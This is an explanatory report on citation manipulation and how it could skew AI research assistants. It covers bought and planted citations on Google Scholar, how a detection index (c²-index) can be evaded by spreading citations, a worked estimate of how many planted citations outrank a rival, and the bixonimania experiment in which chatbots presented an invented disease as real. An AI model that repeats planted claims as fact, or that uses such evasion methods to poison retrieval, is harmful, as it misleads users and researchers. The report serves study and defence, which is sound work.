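Google Scholar could plausibly have indexed the phantoms. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Scholar Citations Cannot Be Removed* (2008) quotes a Google employee as saying that the service creates an entry "basically whenever we learn" that a book or article exists. A false reference could easily make a nonexistent work seem real.

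### A cat with 132 citations

All 380 citations came from the fictional scientist's own papers, so excluding self-citations would have reduced the count to zero. In July 2024, Reese Richardson of Northwestern University and Nick Wise, who both investigate research fraud, avoided this problem by using different names for the citing authors. Richardson (2024) describes in *Engineering the world’s highest cited cat, Larry* how they used Mathgen, a relative of SCIgen that produces nonsensical mathematics, to generate 12 papers credited to Larry, Richardson's grandmother's cat. They then generated 12 papers under other names, each citing all of Larry's, and uploaded everything to ResearchGate.

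This should have given Larry 12 × 12 = 144 citations. After two weeks, Google Scholar showed 132 and an h-index of 11, because it had missed the citations for one paper. The work took about an hour. Larry's 132 citations beat the previous record for a cat, 107, held by a Siamese whose owner had made him co-author of a physics paper.

Richardson and Wise had copied the method from a company that advertised with "before" and "after" screenshots of its clients' Google Scholar profiles. The clients had apparently bought between 50 and 500 citations each, many of them from Mathgen papers by authors such as Pythagoras and Galileo. The company also mentioned Scopus in its advertisement, but Richardson and Wise found no evidence that it had raised anyone's citation count there.

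### Citations from deleted papers

Authorea deleted the fictional scientist's account and papers two weeks after publishing them. Google Scholar kept the citations, and Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that a manipulator could plant papers, wait for Google Scholar to index them, and then delete the evidence. Their test is not conclusive, because OSF and ResearchGate did not delete anything. If those sites held the same papers, their copies could have kept the citations in the index.

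Real profiles provide better evidence. The team examined five suspicious authors in detail and found that 32% of the papers citing them had disappeared from the websites that hosted them, but the citations still counted. The team could not tell whether the hosts or the uploaders had deleted the papers. The Mathgen papers that cited the advertised company's clients had also disappeared from ResearchGate but remained in Google Scholar. ResearchGate's chief executive told *Science* that ResearchGate had not known that sellers deleted papers after they were indexed.

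Some of these citations may disappear once Google Scholar revisits the page, as those from the Granada pilot document did. But a manipulator may need them for only a few months, until a job application or a promotion. The delay also hurts innocent authors who want to remove fake citations. *How do Google and Google Scholar find, index and update content*, a help page for the preprint server SSRN, warns that Google Scholar gives authors no tool to request a removal, so they can only wait, even after the host has deleted the citing paper.

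### Fifty citations for $300

Google Scholar citations are worth money because employers look at them. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed academics at ten top-ranked universities, and most respondents said they considered citation counts when evaluating candidates. Of these, more than 60% took the counts mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 people replied to over 30,000 invitations, so the results may not represent academics even at those universities.

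The team found a seller while investigating one of the five suspicious authors. Many of the papers citing this author came from a single ResearchGate account, which belonged to a website offering an "H-index & Citations Booster". The team wrote to the seller as the fictional scientist and was offered 50 citations for $300 or 100 for $500. The seller promised that the citations would come from papers in 22 peer-reviewed journals, 14 of them supposedly indexed in Scopus.

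The team bought 50 citations and named ten of the fictional scientist's papers to be cited. Within 40 days, five newly published papers had provided all 50, so each must have cited all ten. Four of the five came from the same journal. Techdirt's *Is Your Google Scholar Profile Looking A Bit Empty* quotes a report in *Nature* that the citations came from 22 journals, but that was the number of journals on the seller's list.

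This journal mainly published chemistry, but the four papers were about the politics of fake news and appeared one after another in a special issue. Two of the five citing papers mentioned none of their listed references in the text. The other three left out 90%, 73% and 69% of theirs.

The purchase probably didn't change the h-index, despite the seller's name for the service. If all 20 papers had 19 citations beforehand, ten of them now had 24 and the other ten still had 19, so the h-index stayed at 19.

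Other authors had evidently bought citations too. Three of the five papers cited the same 23 works by one author, and all five cited the same 18 works by another. When the team examined everything the journal had published in the first half of 2023, it found 11 authors who had each received ten or more citations from several papers. Eight papers, for instance, cited the same 33 works by one author.

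The pattern suggests that the seller uses each paper to cite several customers, but it doesn't prove that any particular author paid. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, point out that sellers may cite uninvolved authors to make a reference list look more natural. They collected almost 3,000 papers from five ResearchGate accounts that they suspected of selling citations, and found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author got 224 of 436 ResearchGate citations from such groups. But the software captured only about a quarter of the references and citations, so some lists that looked identical may have differed in the part it missed.

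The purchase shows that people can buy references in journal articles as well as in PDFs on open websites. These references could also enter curated indexes if the journal is indexed. But Ibrahim and colleagues tracked their 50 citations only on Google Scholar, and the claim about Scopus came from the seller.

### Five suspicious profiles

To find real authors who might have manipulated their citations, the team collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles by following links between co-authors. It kept authors with at least ten publications and 200 citations whose annual citations had risen tenfold in a year that accounted for at least a quarter of their total. Of the 1,016 authors who remained, 114 had received 18 or more citations from a single paper. Only about one citing paper in a thousand cited the same author that many times.

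The team chose five of these 114 who got an especially large share of their citations from such papers by other people. It compared each with an author in a similar field who had started publishing at about the same time and had similar numbers of papers and citations.

In each author's peak year, Scopus showed fewer citations than Google Scholar, on average 96% fewer for the suspicious authors and 43% fewer for the matched ones. The citing papers looked odd too. For one suspicious author, the ten papers with the most citations to that author all cited the same 45 works. One two-page paper cited another suspicious author 29 times in its bibliography but contained only one reference in its text.

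The team picked these five as the worst cases, so the 96% doesn't show how a typical buyer's profile would look. Authors with no sign of manipulation also lost 43% of their citations in Scopus, so a drop between the two indexes isn't enough to show manipulation.

### The c²-index

All five authors received many citations from each of a few papers. Ibrahim and colleagues defined the citation concentration index, or c²-index, to measure this pattern. It is the largest number n such that n papers each cite an author at least n times. It resembles the h-index but counts citing papers instead of cited ones. If five papers each cite an author ten times and all other papers cite the author only once, the author's c²-index is 5.

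Honest authors can have a high c²-index if they have written a lot of work that others cite together. Some Nobel laureates exceed 40. The team therefore also calculated an adjusted c²-index, which is the index multiplied by the share of the author's citations that come from the papers citing the author at least n times. If 40 papers cite someone at least 40 times each and provide a tenth of that person's citations, the adjusted index is 40 × 0.1 = 4.

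Collecting the data from Google Scholar is slow, so the team used Microsoft Academic Graph to calculate both figures for every scientist with at least 100 citations there. Only about 1% had a c²-index above 12. The adjusted index was at least 2 for 14,441 scientists and at least 5 for 485, but no Nobel laureate scored above 2. Four scientists known from public scandals, including one who had manipulated peer review to gain citations, all scored above 5. Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often an innocent author would score that high, and nobody has checked what the other high scorers did.

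Ibrahim and colleagues did not apply the index to the Granada experiment, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Six planted documents each cited 32 papers by Torres-Salinas, which gives him a c²-index of 6. The documents accounted for about 189 of his 416 citations, so his adjusted index is 6 × 189/416, or about 2.7. The raw index is well below 12 and would hardly attract attention, but the adjusted index is higher than any Nobel laureate's.

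The estimate is probably too low. Google Scholar apparently still counted the pilot document, which cited 36 of his publications. With this seventh document, the c²-index is 7 and the adjusted index is 7 × 225/416, or about 3.8. Genuine papers by colleagues who often cited him could raise the adjusted index further. But Microsoft Academic Graph left out many documents that Google Scholar counts, including those on ResearchGate, so the laureates might also score higher on Google Scholar.

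For Delgado López-Cózar, the same six documents give an adjusted index of only about 2.0 because he already had 862 citations. It takes more fake citations for a better-known author to stand out.

A manipulator can also avoid a high score by spreading the citations over more documents. Suppose an author with 32 papers has 227 genuine citations, all from documents that cite the author once, and planted documents add another 192. In every row of the following table, each paper gains six citations, so the effect on the author's total, h-index and i10-index is the same.

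| Planted documents | Author's papers cited in each | c²-index | Adjusted c²-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 16 | 12 | 5.5 |
| 48 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 96 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 192 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Spreading the citations over a few more documents backfires, since 12 documents with 16 citations each produce a higher score than six with 32. With 48 documents, the author is back within the laureates' range. With 192, the profile looks just like that of someone cited once in every document, and the adjusted index is 1 because all the citations count towards the share. A language model can produce 192 documents cheaply, and a seller can fill the rest of each reference list with other customers' papers.

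Small purchases are hard to detect even without this precaution. If an author with 450 ordinary citations bought the team's package of 50, five papers would cite the author ten times each. The c²-index would be 5, and the adjusted index would be 5 × 50/500 = 0.5.

The c²-index is weakest when somebody wants to promote one paper, which is the case that matters most to a search tool that ranks papers by citation count. If a hundred planted documents each cited that paper and nothing else by its author, the paper would gain a hundred citations while the author's c²-index stayed at 1.

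Something close to this may already have happened. Retraction Watch reported on preprints by non-existent authors, and 15 of those on SSRN cited the same conference paper. When investigators looked, the paper had 91 citations, nearly all from preprint servers. At least one of the fakes also cited several other works by the same researcher, so his c²-index might still have risen. He denied any involvement. The two fake journals that Richardson examined in 2025 also spread their references widely. They had published 385 different articles with a median of around 80 references, and about 3,000 references appeared in more than one article.

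Some self-citation is still easy to spot. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) describes a postdoctoral researcher who uploaded ten short documents to the preprint server TechRxiv within two days. In five of them, he was an author of all 37 works in the reference list. Excluding self-citations lowered his Google Scholar h-index from 19 to 13, and also excluding sources with little or no peer review lowered it to 9. A year after another researcher complained, the documents were still online and TechRxiv's owner, IEEE, said it was investigating.

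### Google and PhilPapers

Google soon removed Larry's citations but left those that the advertised company had sold. In December 2025, Retraction Watch asked Google for comment on the TechRxiv case and received no answer. Google also did not reply to Times Higher Education's *Google Scholar’s citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (2025), which was about honest mistakes. Google Scholar had ranked one academic first in educational leadership because it credited him with more than 80,000 citations of a research guide he had only translated. He corrected his profile when the reporter told him. Neither article mentions any new safeguard, though Google had meanwhile added an AI interface, Google Scholar Labs.

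The philosophy database PhilPapers acted faster, removing all of the two fake journals' articles within a week of Richardson's post. Google Scholar had picked up many of them through PhilPapers.

By then, some of the journals' articles had also reached readers through Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears with ordinary search results. Richardson recorded three cases in which it cited articles from one of the two journals. Those articles existed mainly for their reference lists, but the summaries drew on their text. The bought citations may have played no part in this, because a search engine can find an article by matching its words to the question.

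## Which AI research assistants rank papers by citations

The makers of several AI research assistants say their tools rank papers partly by citation counts, but they rarely disclose how much weight the counts carry.

### Google Scholar Labs

Scholar Labs, which Google (2025) launched on 18 November 2025, uses AI to search Google Scholar. It therefore relies on the same index in which Ike Antkare, Larry the cat and the Granada researchers gained their citations.

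A user types a research question, such as how caffeine affects short-term memory. Google Scholar Labs splits the question into topics, searches Google Scholar for all of them, and picks out papers that answer the question as a whole. Below each paper, it briefly explains how the paper answers the question. According to infoDOCKET's *Say Hello to Google Scholar Labs* (2025), Google takes this explanation from the paper's full text if available.

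Google told The Verge that Scholar Labs ranks papers partly by how often and how recently other papers have cited them. The home page of *Google Scholar* describes the ranking of ordinary searches in the same words. Contrary to a common report, Scholar Labs does not ignore citation counts, but only lacks a way for users to sort or filter by them. Newly planted citations are recent by definition, so they could make an old, forgotten paper look as if researchers had rediscovered it.

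In *Scholar Labs Early Review*, Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's libraries, describes a day of testing Scholar Labs right after its launch. For one question, it ran 11 different searches, then seemed to merge the results into one list and work down it, judging each paper's relevance. It paused after every ten relevant papers, and the user could click for more. It stopped for good after 50 relevant papers or 300 evaluated results, whichever came first. It found 50 relevant papers by about the 96th result for one broad question, but only 26 in 300 results for a narrower one.

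Tay inferred these limits from the interface, and a few searches stopped earlier. The limits may have changed, because Google Scholar updated Scholar Labs in 2026 and opened it to all logged-in users.

If Tay's account is right, citations could matter in two ways. They could move a paper into the 300 that the software evaluates, say from 320th place to 290th. They could also move a paper up the list, so that it appears among the first ten instead of after several clicks. For the broad question, users could not have reached a relevant paper in 120th place, although it was well within the 300. Nobody outside Google knows whether the model that judges relevance also receives the citation counts.

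Phantom papers, which exist only in other papers' reference lists, will probably not appear in Scholar Labs results, no matter how many citations they have. Google Scholar marks such entries "[citation]", and Tay never saw one in Scholar Labs, perhaps because they contain too little text to evaluate.

Google's spokesperson also told infoDOCKET that each result names the website it comes from, so users can easily spot a preprint. The website's name could help a user who comes across a planted document, but it does little against planted citations, because the paper they promote may be on a reputable publisher's website.

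### Consensus

Consensus, a search engine that summarises what studies say about a question, uses citation counts to help rank papers. *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (Tay, 2025) describes the process, partly in the company's own words. Consensus searches about 200 million papers, mainly from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, by keyword and by meaning. It re-ranks the top 1,500 results by how well they match the question and "how strong the research is", judged partly by citation count, recency and the journal's reputation. It then refines the top 20.

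The re-ranking matters because Consensus summarises at most 10, 20 or 50 papers, depending on the mode. In one of Tay's examples, the most thorough mode ran 20 searches and found 1,047 papers, including 43 found by following citations. It removed duplicates, papers without abstracts and papers of low relevance, then chose 50 of the remaining 573. The 51st-ranked paper would have needed to rise only one place to be included in the report.

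Even one paper can visibly change the result. For some questions, Consensus displays a "Consensus Meter" with the share of studies counted as "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". When Tay asked whether chess training improves children's academic performance, the meter covered 17 studies, with seven (41%) counted as "yes" and four as "no". If planted citations had brought in one more "yes" study in place of a "no", the "yes" share would have risen to 47%.

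Elastic, which supplied Consensus's search software, says in *Consensus upgrades academic research platform with advanced semantic search and AI tools* that an earlier version of Consensus also used how quickly a paper gained citations. Speed is a risky signal because planted citations tend to appear together. The 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought for their fictional scientist all appeared within 40 days. Tay's description of the newer version does not mention speed, so Consensus may have stopped using it.

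Citation counts can also influence users directly. Consensus lets them filter papers by citation count and labels some "Highly Cited". According to the University of Virginia Library, the label comes with a warning that these papers' results are not necessarily more valid.

In *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, Tay (2025) doubts that these signals measure quality even when nobody manipulates them. Reviews and methods papers collect citations differently from specialised studies, and he asks whether Consensus adjusts for this. Older studies with positive results often have more citations than the newer studies that refute them.

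### Keenious and Elicit

The search tool Keenious publishes a more detailed account of its ranking. It searches the titles and abstracts of about 167 million publications from OpenAlex and orders the results by relevance. It then makes "modest" adjustments for six other signals, which are supposed to reorder only publications of similar relevance.

Two of Keenious's six signals use citations. The first is a publication's citation count, which includes only citations from other publications in Keenious's index. That index excludes master's theses, book chapters, meeting abstracts and retracted works, among other things, so a citation from a PDF in Google Scholar isn't counted unless the PDF also gets into this narrower index.

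The second is field-weighted citation impact, which is normally a publication's citation count divided by the average for publications of the same field, year and type. Six extra citations therefore add 3 to the measure if the average is 2, but only 0.1 if the average is 60. This adjustment is fairer to small fields, but it also makes planted citations more effective in those fields and for recent papers in general.

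The remaining signals are recency, language, type of publication, and whether the journal or other outlet is in the Norwegian Scientific Index, a national register of recognised outlets. Listed outlets get a boost, and those in the register's upper level get a larger one. Unlisted outlets get no penalty. A promoted paper in an unlisted journal would therefore rank slightly below a similar paper in a listed one.

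Keenious puts relevance first by default, but a user can sort the results by "Most cited". Keenious then reorders the publications it has already selected, normally up to 1,000, by citation count alone. A barely relevant paper with many planted citations could rise to the top of that list.

Elicit, which finds papers and extracts data from them, ranks 138 million papers mainly by how closely their meaning matches the question. It also considers "features like citation count and recency". Language models then review the top 1,000 for relevance, and the user sees between 4 and 1,000 papers, depending on the subscription and the task. The citation data come from Semantic Scholar, according to Elicit's help pages.

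Planted citations would matter here mainly for papers close to 1,000th place, which would still have to pass the relevance review. A user who sees only the top four would probably not notice any difference. However, in a description of its search method for researchers to cite, Elicit mentions only relevance and gives the number of papers selected as 500 instead of 1,000. The two texts may describe different versions of the tool.

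### Semantic Scholar's published ranking model

Semantic Scholar supplies data to several of these tools, and its own search engine offers the closest look at how a ranking can use citations. In *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar*, Feldman (2020) explains how the research institute Ai2, which owns Semantic Scholar, built the ranking model that the search engine used at the time. Ai2 may have replaced that model since.

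The search engine first retrieved 1,000 papers, and the model then re-ranked them using 22 features. Three of these involved citations: the total, the number classed as "key", and the total divided by the paper's age. The most influential feature was how much of the query appeared in the title.

The model learned from about three years of users' clicks, but Feldman's team first removed about a third of the data because the clicks did not seem to make sense. The team kept a search only if the clicked papers all beat the unclicked ones in at least one of five respects: citation count, recency, and how well the title, authors and venue matched the query.

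The team then tested the model on 250 real queries. The test required the top results to match every part of the query and to be in order of either citations or recency. The final model passed 93% of the time. Its preference for cited papers therefore came partly from the developers' view that citations and recency make a paper important, not just from users' behaviour.

They also constrained every feature except age to push a paper's score in only one direction. With everything else equal, an additional citation could never lower a paper's score. The model could not treat a sudden batch of citations from unknown authors as suspicious, because none of the 22 features, except perhaps the count of "key" citations, described the citing papers.

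### When the user or another program asks for citations

Ai2 also makes Asta, a set of AI research tools that includes Paper Finder. According to Ai2's *Paper Finder*, which describes a published snapshot of the software, a language model judges the relevance of each retrieved paper. The program then weighs relevance along with any other criteria in the user's request, such as "early works" or "influential". Ai2 does not specify how the program measures influence, but citation counts are an obvious way to do it. A request for influential papers on a topic is therefore probably easier to manipulate than a request for papers on the topic.

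Ai2 explains that Asta's literature search also follows citations from one paper to another. A planted document could therefore lead Asta to the papers the document cites, whatever their citation counts.

Other AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps) can use Ai2's database too. Ai2 lets them request an author's citation count and h-index along with the author's name and papers. How an agent uses these numbers depends on its instructions. Remote OpenClaw's *Asta MCP*, a third-party set of instructions, tells an agent to search for papers by relevance and then to rank or present the top ones by citation count and recency. One line of instructions can therefore make an agent give citations a lot of weight, even if the database's own search gives them little.

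Ai2 has also begun counting how often Asta cites each paper. Ai2's *Making AI citations count with Asta* calls this "a citation count for the AI era" and presents it as a way to credit researchers whose work AI systems use. If planted citations got a paper into Asta's answers, they would raise this count too.

Much less is known about Undermind, a rival of Consensus that searches roughly the same sources. Tay calls its search "fully blackbox". Tay's earlier comparison, *Ai2 Paper Finder and Futurehouse PaperQA2*, found that Paper Finder displayed each step of its search, and that a search tool based on PaperQA2, a program by the research organisation FutureHouse, displayed its reasoning about the papers it found. These details can help a user understand why a paper appears, but they do not necessarily show how much weight each signal has.

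| Tool | Index or source of papers | Use of citation counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar Labs | Google Scholar | How often and how recently cited; weight unknown | *Google Scholar* |
| Consensus | Mainly OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar | Re-ranking of the top 1,500; weight unknown | Tay |
| Keenious | Selected OpenAlex records | Two modest adjustments after relevance; optional sorting | Keenious |
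| Elicit | 138 million papers; counts from Semantic Scholar | One feature in the first ranking; weight unknown | Elicit |
| Semantic Scholar (2020) | About 190 million papers | Three of 22 features | Feldman |
| OpenScholar | 45 million open-access papers, plus searches | Part of the re-ranking score | Asai and colleagues |
| Asta Paper Finder | Ai2's own index | Probably when the user asks for influential papers | Ai2 |
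| Undermind | Mainly OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar | Unknown | Tay |
| PaperQA2 | Not established | Not established | Tay |

Only Scholar Labs is known to take its counts from Google Scholar, so the experiments with Antkare, Pantani-Contador, Larry and the fictional scientist have little direct bearing on the other tools. To influence Consensus or Elicit through citation counts, a manipulator would have to get planted documents and their references into OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar.

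### How far six citations could move a paper

The Granada experiment added about six citations to each paper. A simple formula can illustrate how much that might matter to a tool that combines relevance with citation counts:

score = relevance + w × ln(1 + citations)

The weight w sets how much citations matter, and the natural logarithm, ln, makes each additional citation count for less than the one before. Adding a score for how well a paper matches the query to a score for the paper itself is an established method. GVSU's *Summon*, a guide to a library search product, describes a ranking of this kind, in which citation counts contribute to the paper's own score. The logarithm is an assumption, and none of the makers of the tools above has published this formula.

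A paper that goes from 0 to 6 citations gains w × ln 7, or about 1.95w. A paper that goes from 100 to 106 gains w × ln(107/101), or about 0.06w. The same six documents therefore help the uncited paper about 34 times as much.

Whether 1.95w is enough depends on the competition. Suppose a paper has no citations, and a rival has c citations and a relevance score that is higher by d. With k planted citations, the paper overtakes the rival when

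1 + k > (1 + c) × e^(d/w)

where e is about 2.718. The table shows the smallest k that satisfies this, assuming that relevance scores range from 0 to 1.

| Rival's lead in relevance (d) | Weight (w) | Citations needed if the rival has 3 | Citations needed if the rival has 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 4 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 274 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 29 | 746 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 593 | 14,989 |

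Six citations are enough only against the rival with three citations and the same relevance. With ten fake documents, a manipulator could overcome a relevance lead of 0.1 if the weight w is 0.1. If w is 0.02, overcoming the same lead takes hundreds of fake documents, even against an obscure rival.

Giving citations a low weight, as Keenious says it does, therefore protects well against the promotion of less relevant papers. But when two papers are equally relevant, any positive weight puts the one with more citations first. On a narrow topic, several little-cited papers may fit a question about equally well, so a handful of planted citations could decide which comes first.

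Real rankings may behave quite differently. Semantic Scholar's 2020 model was built from decision trees, which compare each feature with a series of thresholds. Six extra citations could matter a lot if they move a paper across a threshold, but would otherwise change nothing. One of the model's features divided citations by the paper's age, which favours new papers. Six citations add six per year to a one-year-old paper but only 0.6 per year to a ten-year-old one.

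### Language models' preference for highly cited papers

A language model may favour well-known papers even if the search software gives no weight to citations. Algaba and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*. They took papers from major machine-learning conferences, hid the citations in the text, and asked GPT-4 to suggest references to fill the gaps without searching. Its suggestions resembled the original references but leaned more towards highly cited papers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for year, venue, title length and number of authors, and they found the same tendency in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

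The models did not look up citation counts. They presumably knew of famous papers because many documents in their training data mentioned them. Planted documents could increase that familiarity only if they entered a later model's training data, where they would add a few dozen mentions, compared with the thousands that a famous paper receives. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the same models would choose among papers returned by a search.

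An agent that receives a paper's citation count along with its abstract might treat a high count as a sign of reliability, as many people do, and favor that paper over one that contradicts it. A researcher could test this without planting anything, by giving a model two conflicting abstracts with their citation counts, asking which finding is right, and then swapping the counts and asking again. If the model's answer often changed with the counts, planted citations could influence an assistant's conclusions as well as which papers it finds.

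### Direct tests of planted citations

The makers' documents show that several AI research assistants use citation counts, so it is reasonable to infer that these assistants would rank a paper higher if someone planted citations to it. But neither the documents nor Tay's reviews report an experiment in which somebody added citations to a paper and checked whether an assistant ranked it higher or gave a different answer, so the size of the effect is unknown.

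Anyone could measure how citations affect rankings in the 2020 Semantic Scholar model, which Ai2 published as *s2search*. The model scores a list of papers against a query. A researcher could score the same list twice, changing only one paper's citation figures, and see how many extra citations that paper needs to pass each of its neighbours. This would replace the assumed formula with a real one, though only for a model that may no longer be in use.

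Testing Consensus or Scholar Labs would be harder, because outsiders cannot edit the counts those tools use. Researchers would have to get planted documents into the right index and ask the same questions before and after. They would have to ask each question several times, since Tay found that Consensus's most thorough mode ranked papers slightly differently when he repeated a search minutes later. They would also have to track similar papers that received no planted citations, to rule out an update to the tool that had moved all the papers.

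## Bixonimania, an invented eye disease that chatbots described as real

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether AI tools would repeat planted text as fact. She made up a disease called bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turned people's eyelids pink, and planted fake papers about it. Within a month, chatbots were describing the disease as real. A medical journal later published a paper that also described it as real and cited one of the fake papers.

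According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Osmanovic Thunström had the idea while teaching students where language models get their training data. She wanted a clear case that would leave "breadcrumbs throughout the whole system". Chris Stokel-Walker reported the outcome in *Nature* on 7 April 2026, in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*.

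### Two blog posts and two preprints

Osmanovic Thunström's team began with two posts on the blogging site Medium on 15 March 2024. It then submitted two papers to Preprints.org, a free preprint server supported by the publisher MDPI. Both papers listed Lazljiv Izgubljenovic as lead author. The name means roughly "lying loser", and the university given for him does not exist.

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) presents software that supposedly recognises the disease with 92% accuracy from photographs of eyelids. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which people spent up to twelve hours a day near a blue lamp for four weeks, after which their eyelids were 15% more pigmented.

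The team made little effort to hide the fabrication. The results section of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and the trial recruited "Fifty made-up individuals". Both papers credit their funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery". One thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise.

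A reader who skipped the jokes could still have noticed the scientific errors. The "blue light" in both papers has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The trial reports on people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. Participants were supposedly assigned to two groups at random, but before the trial began, one group rated the pinkness of their eyelids at an average of 7 out of 10 and the other at 4. The first group's average then rose by three points to 10, which is possible only if every member gave the maximum rating. The trial paper also cites papers about bixonimania from 2023, the year before the team published the name.

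The abstracts, though, leave out the plainest admissions that the papers are made up. Some AI research assistants, such as Keenious and OpenScholar, search only abstracts or short passages, so they could pick up the disease, its cause and its prevalence without those admissions.

### What the chatbots answered, and when

On 13 April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini described it as "caused by excessive exposure to blue light". That month, OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

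| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | The team publishes two blog posts |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 15 April 2024 | Preprints.org receives the paper on detecting it |
| 26 April 2024 | That paper goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The paper on the trial goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the trial |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts its paper |
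| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org takes down both preprints |

The preprints about bixonimania, which looked like scientific papers, cannot explain the chatbots' answers of 13 April. Preprints.org did not receive the first one until 15 April and put it online on 26 April. Until then, the team had published only the two blog posts about bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström did say in an interview that she had not expected preprints, which she called "academia's sort of tabloids", to carry so much weight.

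Copilot and Gemini probably found the posts by searching the web, since the posts were 29 days old, which is very little time to train a model on them and release it. If so, the early answers provide little evidence about training data, the subject that prompted the experiment.

Copilot may have answered without drawing on the posts, since a language model asked about an unfamiliar disease may treat it as real. The phrase "intriguing and relatively rare" would fit almost any unfamiliar disease. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an earlier study of made-up medical details, in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues found that a single misleading phrase in a question can be enough to produce a confident wrong answer.

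Gemini's answer is somewhat better evidence, because nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests blue light. But Gemini could have taken the cause from the question if the user had mentioned blue light. The strongest evidence is the answers given to users who asked about their eyelids without naming the disease. A chatbot is very unlikely to invent the same name by chance, so it must have got the name from something the team wrote or from somebody repeating it.

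It is harder to tell which text a chatbot used after the preprints went online. The preprint *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* states that the disease affects about one person in 90,000, but a chatbot that repeated this figure could have taken it from a blog post instead, since one was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" To isolate the effect of the academic format, the team would have needed to ask the same questions about three invented diseases: one described only in blog posts, one only in a preprint and one nowhere.

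The false answers lasted well beyond the first month. According to Smithsonian magazine, ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025 to a user who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. After the *Nature* article appeared, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. They could have done so without becoming better at recognising fake papers, because many news articles by then described bixonimania as a hoax and a chatbot could repeat them. The name is therefore no longer useful for testing newer models, and the models that gave the April 2024 answers have long since been replaced.

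### Whether clinical-looking text is more convincing

A much larger experiment offers better evidence on professional-looking text. In *Mapping LLM Susceptibility to Medical Misinformation Across Clinical Notes and Social Media*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues gave language models false medical claims and recorded how often the models accepted them. They tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*. (The announcement by the lead authors' own institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.)

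The false claims came in three kinds of text. For the first, physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each, such as telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The second was 140 health myths from online forums, and the third was 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. In the basic version of the test, the prompt asked the model to point out any incorrect or fabricated medical information, a warning that a chatbot doesn't get when a user simply asks about sore eyes.

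The models nevertheless accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that they accepted almost 47% of those in discharge notes but only 9% of the myths from social media. Eyal Klang, a senior author, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

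The comparison does not quite isolate the effect of style, because the notes and the forum posts also differed in other ways. The forum myths were already in circulation, so the models' training data probably included text debunking them. The recommendations in the discharge notes were new, often sounded harmless, and appeared among pages of accurate information about a real patient. Models also rarely accepted the false claims in the physicians' scenarios, although these were clinical texts too. A fairer test of style would put the same false claim into a discharge note and a forum post.

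Omar and colleagues came closer to such a test by keeping the claims the same and rewriting each prompt with ten kinds of faulty reasoning. The models were more likely to accept a claim when the prompt appealed to authority or used a "slippery slope" argument, which warns that one small step will lead to disaster. Most of the other kinds made no difference or made the models less likely to accept the claim. When the prompt argued that a claim was true because many people believed it, acceptance fell to about one in eight.

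Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with over 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The largest current models may therefore accept a considerably smaller share than the overall figure suggests.

None of this contradicts the dates in the bixonimania case. Omar and colleagues put the false text directly into the prompt, so their experiment tested whether a model accepts false text it has been given. A chatbot that searches the web has to find the text first. Hardly anything else on the web can have mentioned bixonimania in April 2024, so the two blog posts had little competition. An academic format might matter more for a false claim about a real disease, where the planted document has to compete with accurate sources.

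### A citation from a medical journal

The preprint about the trial also convinced human researchers. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical term for dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in northern India. It appeared in November 2024 in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal published by Springer Nature. In the discussion, the three dermatologists described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the fake trial, the fourth of the paper's 13 references.

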